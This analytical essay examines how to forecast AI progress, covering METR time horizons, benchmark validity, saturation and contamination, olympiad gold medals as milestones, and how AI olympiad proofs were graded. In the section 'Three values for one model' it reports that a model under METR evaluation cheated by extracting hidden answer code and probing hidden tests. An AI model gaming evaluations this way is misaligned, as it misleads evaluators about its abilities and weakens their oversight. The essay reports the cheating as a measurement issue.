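Changing only the doubling time among the three estimates moves the projected date from January 2027 to February 2028. A forecaster who thinks that new training methods changed the pace in 2024 will choose 89 days, and one who suspects that the recent speed-up is temporary will choose 196, but the data are not sufficient to decide between them. The uncertainty about the starting point matters even more, since the interval from 5 to 66 hours spans 3.7 doublings, almost as many as are needed to reach the threshold.

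Every date in the table also depends on growth staying exponential. METR uses an exponential curve because, when it introduced the measure, that curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejected a curve that levels off because it had seen no sign of slowing. But the early part of a levelling curve looks exponential, so the trend contains almost no information about when it will end. METR itself points out that small differences in the early data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

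Still, these dates are easier to check than a forecast of a single milestone. Someone who disagrees with a date in the table can say which input they think is wrong, and every new model tests the doubling time. A forecaster who simply gives AI a 16% chance of winning gold by 2025 can't check that forecast until AI wins gold or the deadline passes.

### How robust is the trend?

Critics of METR's graph often criticize the human completion times. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that they come from a very small and biased sample of people. But a bias that affects all tasks equally has little effect on the trend. If METR's professionals are twice as fast as typical ones, every horizon should be twice as long as reported, but the doubling time stays the same.

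*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by redoing METR's analysis with different treatments of the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. At a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date when models reach a given horizon by about five months. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out one bias that would affect the trend. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would appear shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the graph shows.

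Changing the tasks makes a larger difference. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, dropping some old ones and revising others. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although many of the tasks were the same. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new collection is better but accepts that it now measures a slightly different quantity. Its human times are also least reliable at the task lengths the newest models can now handle. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

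Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for an AI as the logarithm of the time they take humans increases. In this fit, difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes and o1's was 40, so some of the rapid growth between them may have come from the small increase in difficulty over that range. A forecaster who extends that pace to longer tasks may overestimate future progress.

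Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has units of equal size. A degree Celsius is the same temperature difference anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody can show that ten points on a benchmark always represent the same improvement. Suppose a score rises from 50% to 60% in one year and from 80% to 90% in a later year. The two rises are equal in percentage points, but on the log-odds scale that the ECI uses, the second is exactly twice as large, because the odds of success go up by a factor of 2.25 rather than 1.5. Whether progress has accelerated can therefore depend on the choice of scale.

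This objection is stronger against claims about pace than against forecasts of dates. A forecaster doesn't need a scale with equal units if the trend on it has been straight for years and continues to be. But milestones still have an advantage here, because the date on which a system reaches one doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

### Three values for one model

Someone still has to decide what counts as success on a continuous measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness (the software around a model in a test). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others, it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests METR would use to score it.

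METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. This may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Throwing the attempt out avoids both mistakes, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
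|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. Even at the fastest of METR's three doubling times, that is more than a year of progress. A forecast that a model would reach a horizon of one working month by July 2026 would have been right under one rule and wrong under the other two.

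METR considered none of the three values robust. It instead judged that the model wasn't far beyond its rivals, based partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This judgement was sensible, but it used the trend to interpret the model, when measuring the model was supposed to test the trend.

### Different problems and different software

Errors in a benchmark can distort a curve for years. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch AI introduced the tier in July 2025, with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a corrected version with 43 problems, published in June 2026. The update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.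 In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set.

The corrections can't account for a rise from 5% to 97.6%, so models did improve enormously. But errors in the answer key lower the best models' scores most, because those models find the right answers most often. If 15% of the key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 85%, and a forecaster may think that progress is levelling off. If the forecaster has predicted when a model will reach 90%, someone also has to decide which version of the benchmark applies.

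The harness can affect a score as much as the problems do. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how to act in unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory.

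Both numbers are useful. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair comparison with other companies' models, whereas 99.9% is closer to what the model can do with a harness that suits it. Plotting one company's model at the first kind of score and another's at the second would be a mistake. A forecast of 80% by the end of 2026 would be right with one harness but, based on the September scores, not yet with the other.

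The benchmark also suggests that continuous scores don't always rise smoothly. As of March 2026, the best model had scored about 0.5%. OpenAI's page introducing Astra quotes the foundation's Greg Kamradt, who called the model a "meaningful step change" in performance.

### When the tasks run out

Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the best systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. METR needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't to estimate the model's horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, which is why the upper end of its interval was 66 hours. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even the enlarged collection as nearly saturated, and since May it has warned on its graph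 that values above 16 hours are unreliable. So if a model had reached a one-month horizon in June 2026, the earliest date in the table above, METR couldn't have confirmed it with these tasks.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the alarm about saturation is misplaced. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that the tasks have run out only if one accepts a 50% success rate, which he considers an arbitrary bar. At 80% or 95%, the same tasks still leave plenty of room. That is true as far as it goes, and METR does publish an 80% horizon, but very high success rates are hard to measure. METR explains that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks and would be far more sensitive to faulty ones. If errors make 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model cannot reach 99%.

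Saturation can arrive well before a trend predicts it. One group of researchers measured time horizons for models that must answer without writing out any intermediate reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they predicted that the horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated that it would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra appeared that September, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra had nearly saturated the tasks. The trend was wrong by years, and the tasks that revealed this were almost useless for measuring later progress.

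The usual remedy is to build harder tests. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original collection. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR found some abilities are still improving exponentially. As with January's update, though, new tasks can alter the trend as well as extend it.

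METR has also tried a measure without a maximum score. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and the human is cheaper above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run, and their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

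### Before there is a trend

All of these methods need a model that can do some of the work, which is why Yudkowsky and Christiano had no olympiad trend to extend in 2021. Scoring by points instead of medals wouldn't have helped much, because a system with a 5% chance of solving each problem would solve none of the six about three-quarters of the time. The graph would therefore have shown mostly zeros for years.

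A forecaster in 2021 couldn't have consulted METR's graph. It goes back to 2019, but METR first published it in 2025, after testing old models on tasks that nobody had assembled when those models were new. By 2021, researchers already had smooth curves for how well models predicted text, but nobody knew what value would correspond to an olympiad proof.

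## The case that both miss the capabilities that matter

A third camp doubts both kinds of signal, arguing that a test written for people loses much of its meaning when a machine takes it. If so, a gold medal shows little about general or useful ability, and rising scores on similar tests show little more. Several members point to chess, which AI researchers once treated much as some forecasters now treat the olympiad.

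### The chess precedent

In 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, made four predictions to a meeting of operations researchers about what computers would do within ten years. Simon (1998) gave that date in an email, and the predictions were published in 1958. The first two, reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020), were that a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules kept it out, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.

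The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recounts in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that researchers considered chess among the hardest things people do and part of what makes humans unique. In a paper on the history of chess programs, Newell, Shaw and Simon treated the programs as a sign of progress towards intelligent machines in general. On this view, no machine could beat the champion without much of what makes people intelligent, so a win would mean that general AI was close.

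Both predictions came true about 30 years late, and the second, about proving a theorem, only on a generous reading. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. According to AGIRecord, a website that collects failed AI predictions, the best programs of 1968 still played below master level. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis (2025) counted only one theorem that an AI system had ever proved on its own, the Robbins conjecture in 1996, and rated its importance as middling.

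Deep Blue showed that a machine could outplay the best human by examining enormous numbers of positions, but it had no ability outside chess, and a person had to move its pieces. By about 1990, the best programs were occasionally beating top grandmasters, so anyone who followed their results could see the win coming. That person would have predicted the date far better than Simon and Newell did, but could still have been completely wrong about what the win would mean.

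Ege Erdil, who worked on forecasting at Epoch AI, offers an explanation for the mistake in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). Moravec's paradox is the observation that formal reasoning is easy to build into a machine, while perception and movement are hard. Erdil thinks people judge how hard a task is by how much better the best performers are than the average person. Chess seems hard because players differ hugely in ability, while walking and recognising a cat seem easy because nearly everyone can do them. But nearly everyone can do them only because evolution has refined these abilities over a very long time. Chess and mathematics are too recent for evolution to have done the same, so people are bad at them and machines can overtake people early.

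This gives Erdil a rule of thumb that the larger the gap between the typical person and the best people after equal training, the sooner AI is likely to master the task. The gap is enormous in olympiad mathematics, so Erdil would expect machines to win gold early, perhaps decades before they could do most jobs. He would expect this whether general AI was near or far, so a gold medal can't help him judge how close it is.

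Narayanan reaches a similar conclusion about exams but doesn't accept this theory. He considers Moravec's paradox neither true nor useful and thinks it reflects the values of AI technologists more than the facts, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). The critics agree that exams are poor signals but disagree about whether anyone can predict which tasks AI will be able to do next.

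IBM built Deep Blue only to play chess, while the models that won olympiad gold in 2025 with 35 points were language models, which can also write software and answer questions about law. In an April 2025 interview with Erdil, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that language models give researchers a broad base to build on, which they lacked in 2015. Erdil replied that AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess without human examples, had also seemed very impressive, but that attempts to apply it to mathematics went badly. The olympiad result three months later supported Patel's argument on this point, since language models did carry over to proofs. But Erdil's broader claim was about acting over long periods in unfamiliar settings, which an olympiad doesn't test.

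### Why a pass means less from a machine

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is taken to measure. In The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024), the linguist Emily Bender said AI benchmarks lack it because, in the cases she knew of, their creators hadn't shown that the tests measure understanding.

Exams for people can be short because examiners can assume that candidates have many basic abilities. Nearly everyone who passes the bar exam can also remember last week's meeting with a client and notice when two instructions conflict, so nobody tests for these abilities. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that this reveals very little about whether it can practise law, because the exam gives too much weight to subject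 knowledge, where language models are strong, and too little to practical skills that are much harder to test in a standard format.

Erdil applied the same reasoning to METR's time horizons when Patel raised them. METR has to use compact tasks with clear scores, which he considers very artificial compared with real AI research. It would be reasonable to infer that a person who did well on them would make a good researcher, but the inference fails for an AI, which may lack many abilities that any ordinary person has. His example was a Claude model playing *Pokémon Red*. The model could probably give a stuck player decent advice on leaving a cave called Mount Moon, but when it played the game, it was stuck there for 48 hours.

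Tamay Besiroglu, Erdil's co-founder at the automation company Mechanize, gave the example of a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that seemed to be the best model at competitive programming at the time but wasn't the best at helping people write code. Among human programmers, the two skills are correlated closely enough that companies use contest-style problems to choose junior staff.

Even among people, success in olympiads is only loosely linked to success in research mathematics. Marcus and Davis point out that many leading mathematicians did well in olympiads and many did not, while many medallists became competent but unremarkable mathematicians. They write that contest skills are sometimes useful in research but far from the most important ones. In the comment that Willison republished, Daniel Litt listed what he thought AI still lacked: long-term planning, consistency, the ability to handle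 long contexts, and training data for work where success is hard to define. He added that some of these problems might be solved soon.

Evidence from image recognition suggests that narrow tests can be more useful than this argument implies. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, models that rank higher on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, also rank higher on many other collections. Researchers also built a deliberately different dataset, full of noisy material from the web, and found that the main model designs of the ImageNet era ranked in the same order when trained on it from scratch.

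The actual scores did not carry over, though, even between similar datasets. A gold medal marks an absolute level of performance, and absolute levels transfer badly. So a forecaster may reasonably infer from an olympiad that one model is better than another, but has much less reason to infer what either can do elsewhere. Besiroglu's example also suggests that rankings carry over less reliably between contest problems and paid work than between two collections of images.

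The 2025 olympiad gold medals did provide evidence of reliability, which matters at work. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan lists the gap between capability and reliability as one reason that model tests don't show whether products are useful. Epoch AI thinks reliability was the real achievement of 2025. Each model had a single submission and wrote five proofs without a logical gap, in a format that no program can check. This is relevant to other fields where experts recognise good work but can't reduce it to a formula. Still, each proof was a few hours' work on a question that someone else had posed.

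### Training for the test

A company weakens the evidence further by preparing for a particular contest. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether AI progress is broad, covering most intellectual work, or narrow, covering little beyond contest problems. She thinks a gold medal has a 90% chance if progress is broad and a 30% chance if it is narrow. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so gold would be fairly good evidence of broad progress.

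If AI companies aim for gold by collecting olympiad solutions, hiring medallists to write more, and training a model on all of it, the chance of gold under narrow progress may rise to 80%. The ratio then falls to 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1. The table shows the effect on a forecaster who starts out thinking broad and narrow progress are equally likely.

| | Companies don't aim at the contest | Companies aim at the contest |
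|---|---|---|
| Chance of gold if progress is broad | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of gold if progress is narrow | 30% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio of gold | 3 | 1.1 |
| Belief in broad progress after gold | 75% | 53% |
| Belief in broad progress after no gold | 12.5% | 33% |

If a company trains its model specifically for the olympiad, a gold medal barely changes the forecaster's mind. A failure would change it considerably, but is unlikely. By the value-of-information formula given earlier, the question is worth about 0.30 bits without such targeting and 0.014 bits with it, roughly a twentieth as much.

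Google targeted the contest to some degree. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company said it gave Gemini a selection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and added general hints on olympiad problems to its instructions. OpenAI, by contrast, denied that its result came from a narrow, task-specific method, in an announcement reproduced in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025). Alexander Wei told Scientific American that his team liked mathematics as a testing ground because people can agree on whether a proof is correct, and that the team wanted methods that would also work elsewhere.

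Marcus and Davis complained that neither company had published enough for outsiders to check, and they saw little reason to assume that the unknown methods would work on other kinds of problem. A forecaster can account for this doubt by averaging. If they give OpenAI's claim a 50% chance of being true, the chance of gold under narrow progress is halfway between 30% and 80%, or 55%. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.6, which raises a 50% belief in broad progress to 62%.

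Continuous measures have the same weakness. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks people looking at rising benchmark scores should remember how much companies spend on human experts. By his account, companies pay doctors, PhDs and others billions of dollars to write questions and worked answers aimed at exactly the skills the benchmarks test. If companies add this material steadily, scores will rise smoothly, so a smooth curve doesn't prove that the underlying ability is general.

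A test can lose its value more directly through contamination, which means that its problems or their solutions are in the model's training data. A model that has memorised the answers will pass whether progress is broad or narrow, so the ratio falls to 1. Old benchmarks are especially likely to be contaminated, because people discuss their questions online and companies train models on text from the internet.

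New olympiad problems remove most of the risk that a model has trained on the answers, and they help outsiders test models too. In 2025, a group called MathArena ran models released before the contest on that year's problems, so it could be confident that none had seen the answers. Some contamination may remain if a new problem closely resembles an old one. New problems also don't stop companies from targeting the olympiad, because they can still train on every earlier paper.

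### When capability isn't what matters

Narayanan and Kapoor make a second argument, which would hold even for a perfect test of ability. In AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*, they compare artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that it had gone off and it changed the world at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI. An olympiad gold is hard to dispute, at least when the contest's own markers confirm it, but it lacks the bomb's immediate effect, since a medal by itself changes nothing in a hospital or a law firm.

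They believe that new technology affects the economy only after companies have built products around it, trained staff and reorganised their work. With electricity and computers, this took decades. Definitions of AGI based on benchmarks encourage developers to beat the benchmarks, which may not produce anything useful. Their example is a Metaculus question that defines parity between human and machine intelligence by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science.

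Even the boundary of an ability can be unclear. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a model that plays chess poorly but can use the internet. Asked to win a game, it downloads a chess program and beats everyone. Whether this model is superhuman at chess depends on whether the test's rules allow downloads.

This argument is strongest for forecasts of growth and employment. It is weaker for forecasts about what happens inside one AI company, which can use a new model in its own research the same week, without waiting for other firms to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such research could speed up without limit, but they admit they could be wrong. They recommend early warning systems for AI that improves itself, and they think definitions of AGI fail to provide that early warning.

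### What the critics would follow instead

Critics of both signals still need some basis for a forecast. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) asks which trend to extend to predict when AI will do all work that people can do remotely. No benchmark measures whether AI can do all such work. Extending the trend in labour's share of the US economy gives a wait of a century or more, while extending Nvidia's revenue, his preferred measure, gives seven or eight years if growth doesn't slow.

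Erdil had argued a month earlier, in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), that extending present abilities can also make forecasters too cautious. He reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. The table didn't mention programming, mathematics, reading comprehension or image generation, so someone who had carefully extended every trend in it would have missed the abilities that people cared about nine years later.

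Erdil suggests starting from the human brain for tasks that AI can't yet do at all. He puts the brain's computing power at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which comes to about 10²⁴ operations over a person's first 30 years. AI companies can already afford both, and they have enough data for most tasks. What they lack is a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution needed at most 10⁴⁵ operations to find one. Companies have so far used perhaps 10³⁰ in total, at the top of Erdil's range, and he expects this to grow a thousandfold by 2030. If the amount they need is equally likely to be at any power of ten between those limits, then

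chance of success by 2030 = 3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He then argues that the real figure should be significantly higher, because companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

Unlike olympiad gold, the estimate is at least relevant to the right question. But it depends almost entirely on the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely, and no observation before 2030 would show whether that assumption was reasonable. Supporters of milestones can fairly object that their forecasts, unlike this one, can be proved wrong on a known date.

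Besiroglu proposed a test that is easier to check. He told Patel that he would change his view substantially if an AI could finish an arbitrary new computer game released after its training ended, so that it couldn't have read a guide. This is also a milestone, but he chose it to test abilities he thinks olympiads leave out. ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar environments described earlier, is fairly close to it, and the best score rose steeply between March and September 2026. Its environments are far smaller than a commercial game, but critics who expected this kind of ability to lag for many years should be less confident now.

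### Research mathematics after the gold

Events since July 2025 offer some evidence on whether the olympiad result was another Deep Blue. Before the contest, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would produce "world-class mathematicians" within a year. Marcus and Davis called this pure fantasy.

In the 14 months after the gold, the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% on the original problems to 97.6% on the corrected set. Tier 4 problems are far closer to research than olympiad problems. If the ability behind olympiad gold had been as narrow as Deep Blue's, and nothing else had changed, Tier 4 scores should have stayed low. The rise clearly supports the view that gold was a sign that harder mathematics would soon follow. It doesn't settle whether Schmidt was right, because he gave no test for a world-class mathematician, but the word "fantasy" now looks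 too strong.

Tier 4 is still an exam with known answers. FrontierMath Erdős uses 68 open problems, and AI solved two of them on a fixed budget.

The 97.6% and 3% scores are not directly comparable, because people have already tried and failed to solve the open problems. An excellent mathematician might also solve few or none in the same time. A fixed budget also limits how long a model can work, and a larger one might have produced more solutions. Solving two is still more than Marcus and Davis's history of AI proofs would have led anyone to expect. But the other 66 went unsolved, which shows how little a near-perfect exam score guarantees when the answers are unknown. OpenAI has also claimed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, but the claim is disputed.

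Success in mathematics counts against Marcus more than against Erdil. In December 2024, Erdil listed the abstract reasoning parts of mathematics and science, including AI research, among the work AI would automate early. His doubts were about the other parts of the work. He and Besiroglu also complained in 2025 that no model had produced a mathematical concept a mathematician would find even slightly interesting. Neither a Tier 4 score nor a solved Erdős problem directly addresses that complaint, because a person chose the question in both cases.

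### Research and software after the gold

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested the part of research that exams leave out. They gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and the papers' original authors graded the results.

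The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected their papers. This is close to the split Erdil had described. Writing code and running experiments have fairly clear signs of success, but deciding which experiment would answer an open question does not. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be hard on an approach that differs from their own. The agents were also older than GPT-6 Astra, which appeared in September. Even so, the study is better evidence about research ability than another exam would be, because nobody had divided the research questions into tasks with known answers.

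Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

A small calculation shows how both figures could be true. Suppose coding takes up a share c of the work of releasing a program, AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, and nothing else speeds up. Then

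output = 1 / ((1 − c) + c / 2.8)

Output rises by 30% if coding makes up about 36% of the work, and testing, deciding what to build and agreeing on changes make up the other 64%. Under the same assumptions, even infinitely fast coding would raise output by only 56%. The real figures may have a different cause, since more coding activity doesn't necessarily mean faster coding, and some of the extra code may have been of little use. But the example shows why a model can improve enormously at a benchmark skill while the finished work improves much less.

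These findings favour the third camp on usefulness. The lack of extra downloads supports Narayanan and Kapoor in particular, because better developer tools had not yet led people to download correspondingly more software. The developers' gains may still be real, and a 30% rise in releases would be a large change in most industries. A forecaster could accept these findings and still treat gold as good evidence about hard mathematics problems, where progress afterwards was very fast, but as poor evidence about the economy.

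### What one sequence of events can't show

Olympiad gold came 14 months before models beat Tier 4, but that order does not show that it is a leading indicator of research mathematics, because many other developments also came first. Companies built larger data centres, spent more on training and released several new generations of models, and scores rose on many other benchmarks. Any of these could have led a forecaster to expect higher Tier 4 scores without knowing the olympiad result.

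An olympiad gold medal is useful as a leading indicator only if it improves a forecast that already accounts for other evidence, such as the trend in scores. Testing this would require cases with similar trends but no medal, and the 2025 result is the only case available.

The 2025 gold medals were a noisy measure of what mattered, the ability that the contest sampled. If one of the five problems the models solved had been slightly harder and both companies had finished on 28 points, they would have missed gold with the same models, methods and plans for the following year. Models would probably still have beaten Tier 4 at about the same time.

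No rapid advance towards general AI followed Deep Blue's win at chess, so sceptics can cite it against those who treat the olympiad as a milestone. But the two systems were so different that neither case is a good control for the other. Programming contests, medical exams and other fields may eventually supply more cases, if forecasters write down beforehand what they expect to follow a pass, and by when.

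## What the olympiad results of 2024 to 2026 showed

The best AI scores at the IMO were 28 in 2024, 35 in 2025 and, by the developers' own account, 42 in 2026. The increase is hard to interpret as a trend because the systems worked under very different conditions and different people graded them.

In July 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao used a hypothetical olympiad team to explain how test conditions affect results. The team's leader might give the students several days for each problem, rewrite the problems in a form they find easier, let all six work together, or submit only the best of their solutions. The students would still write every proof, but a team that might miss bronze under exam conditions could then reach gold reliably. If the team did badly anyway, the leader could withdraw it without telling anyone. Tao declined to comment on any company's self-reported score unless the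 company had disclosed its method in advance.

Google DeepMind's 2024 result involved two of these changes. People translated the problems into a formal language by hand, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported that their models worked from the official problems within the contest's time limits. In 2026, companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished and had to answer within a set time, according to an AFP story in The Standard. Huawei's system may also have used tools, since an anonymous summary, 0dev's *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score*, describes it as an agent system and praises its "tool collaboration".

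Two more claims of perfect scores followed that July. Anthropic made one in its *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5, and Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, made the other after testing four models himself.

| System | Score | Time | Tools | Language | Graders | Announced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | 28 | Minutes for one problem, up to three days for others | Lean and a geometry engine | Formal, after translation by hand | Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers | Google DeepMind |
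| OpenAI's experimental model (2025) | 35 | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | None | Natural language | Three former IMO medallists | OpenAI |
| Gemini Deep Think (2025) | 35 | Within the 4.5-hour limit | None reported | Natural language | IMO coordinators | Google DeepMind |
| Huawei's Celia, or Xiaoyi (2026) | 42 | Set limit, length not reported | Reportedly some | Not reported | Reportedly the IMO | Huawei |
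| Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 (2026) | 42 | Set limit, length not reported | Not reported | Not reported | The IMO, by the company's account | Xiaohongshu |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 42 | No time limit reported; a cap on the length of output | None | Natural language | Three AI models, with human experts checking a quarter of the solutions | Anthropic |
| Four models from different companies (2026) | 42 each | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Reportedly AI agents | Deedy Das |

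### Two ways to produce a proof

A proof in Lean is a kind of program, which Lean accepts only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. AlphaProof pairs a language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. Given a problem in Lean, it generates candidate answers and searches through possible proof steps to prove or disprove them. It trains on each proof that Lean accepts, which helps it with harder problems.

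People have written relatively few proofs in Lean, so Google DeepMind had a version of its Gemini model translate about a million ordinary problems into formal ones for AlphaProof to practice on. AlphaProof also kept training during the contest, on variations it generated of the contest problems, until it found a full solution. AlphaGeometry 2, which handled the geometry, solved Problem 4 within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version by adding a point to the figure that created several pairs of similar triangles.

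Lean guarantees that a proof has no logical gap, but it can't check whether someone translated the original problem into Lean correctly. A mistranslation would produce a valid proof of the wrong statement.

A natural-language model reads the problem as printed, writes a long chain of reasoning, and then writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose. Luong and Lockhart write that in Gemini's Deep Think mode, the model explores several possible solutions at once and can combine them before answering. OpenAI's Noam Brown said that his company's model thought for hours. No program checks the finished proof, so it can contain a convincing but false step. *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a Nature Asia press release about the publication of AlphaProof's method in *Nature*, gives the difficulty of checking language models' reasoning as a reason for interest in formal systems.

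Before the 2025 olympiad, companies had trained language models in mathematics largely on problems with short answers, because a computer can mark those automatically. Epoch AI noted at the time that the models were much weaker at proofs as a result.

### Who graded the proofs

Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems, graded Google DeepMind's 2024 solutions under the IMO's scoring rules. In 2025, IMO coordinators graded Google's solutions by the criteria they used for contestants. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said graders found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow.

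Luong and Lockhart state at the end of their announcement that the IMO confirmed the answers were complete and correct, but that its review didn't cover the model or the process that produced them. Outsiders therefore have to trust Google about the time limit and the number of attempts the model made.

OpenAI had three former medallists grade each proof independently and settled a score only when all three agreed. A Reuters report carried by GDN Online called them external graders. OpenAI also published the proofs, so anyone who knew enough mathematics could check them. Strict grading mattered because the model's score of 35 was exactly the cut-off for gold, and one lost point would have meant silver. A blog post quoted in a Hacker News thread, ilreb's *Maxproof* (2026), counts 46 contestants who also scored exactly 35. The post gives 72 golds in total and Axios gave 67, so on either figure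 about two thirds of the gold medallists had the minimum score.

The 2026 results have weaker support. Xiaohongshu said that it submitted its solutions to the IMO organisers for grading and that nobody intervened while the model worked. The AFP story in The Standard cites the official scoreboard for the human results but quotes no IMO official on the AI results, so it has nothing comparable to Dolinar's statement of the year before. Xiaohongshu has promised to release its model openly "in the near future" (Richard Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*), which would let outsiders repeat the test.

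Das's four perfect scores are even weaker evidence. Jurnalul (2026), a Romanian newspaper, reports that AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded them, and criticizes much of the international press for treating them as equivalent to the two Chinese results. One of the four models was Anthropic's own, so Claude may have graded another Claude model's answers. The newspaper isn't a very careful source, since it misdates the 2024 silver.

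Anthropic described its procedure in much more detail. Claude Opus 5 wrote four solutions to each problem. Three AI judges compared all 24 solutions with marking schemes that a model had written and Anthropic had checked against published solutions. A solution counted as correct only if all three judges accepted it. Human experts then graded one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each full marks.

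Requiring agreement helps only if the judges make different mistakes. If each judge missed a particular flaw 20% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would miss it 0.8% of the time. But two of the three judges were Claude models, and judges with similar training may overlook the same flaw, so the true figure could be much closer to 20%. The six solutions that people graded are therefore the strongest part of Anthropic's evidence, and they are enough on their own for a score of 42.

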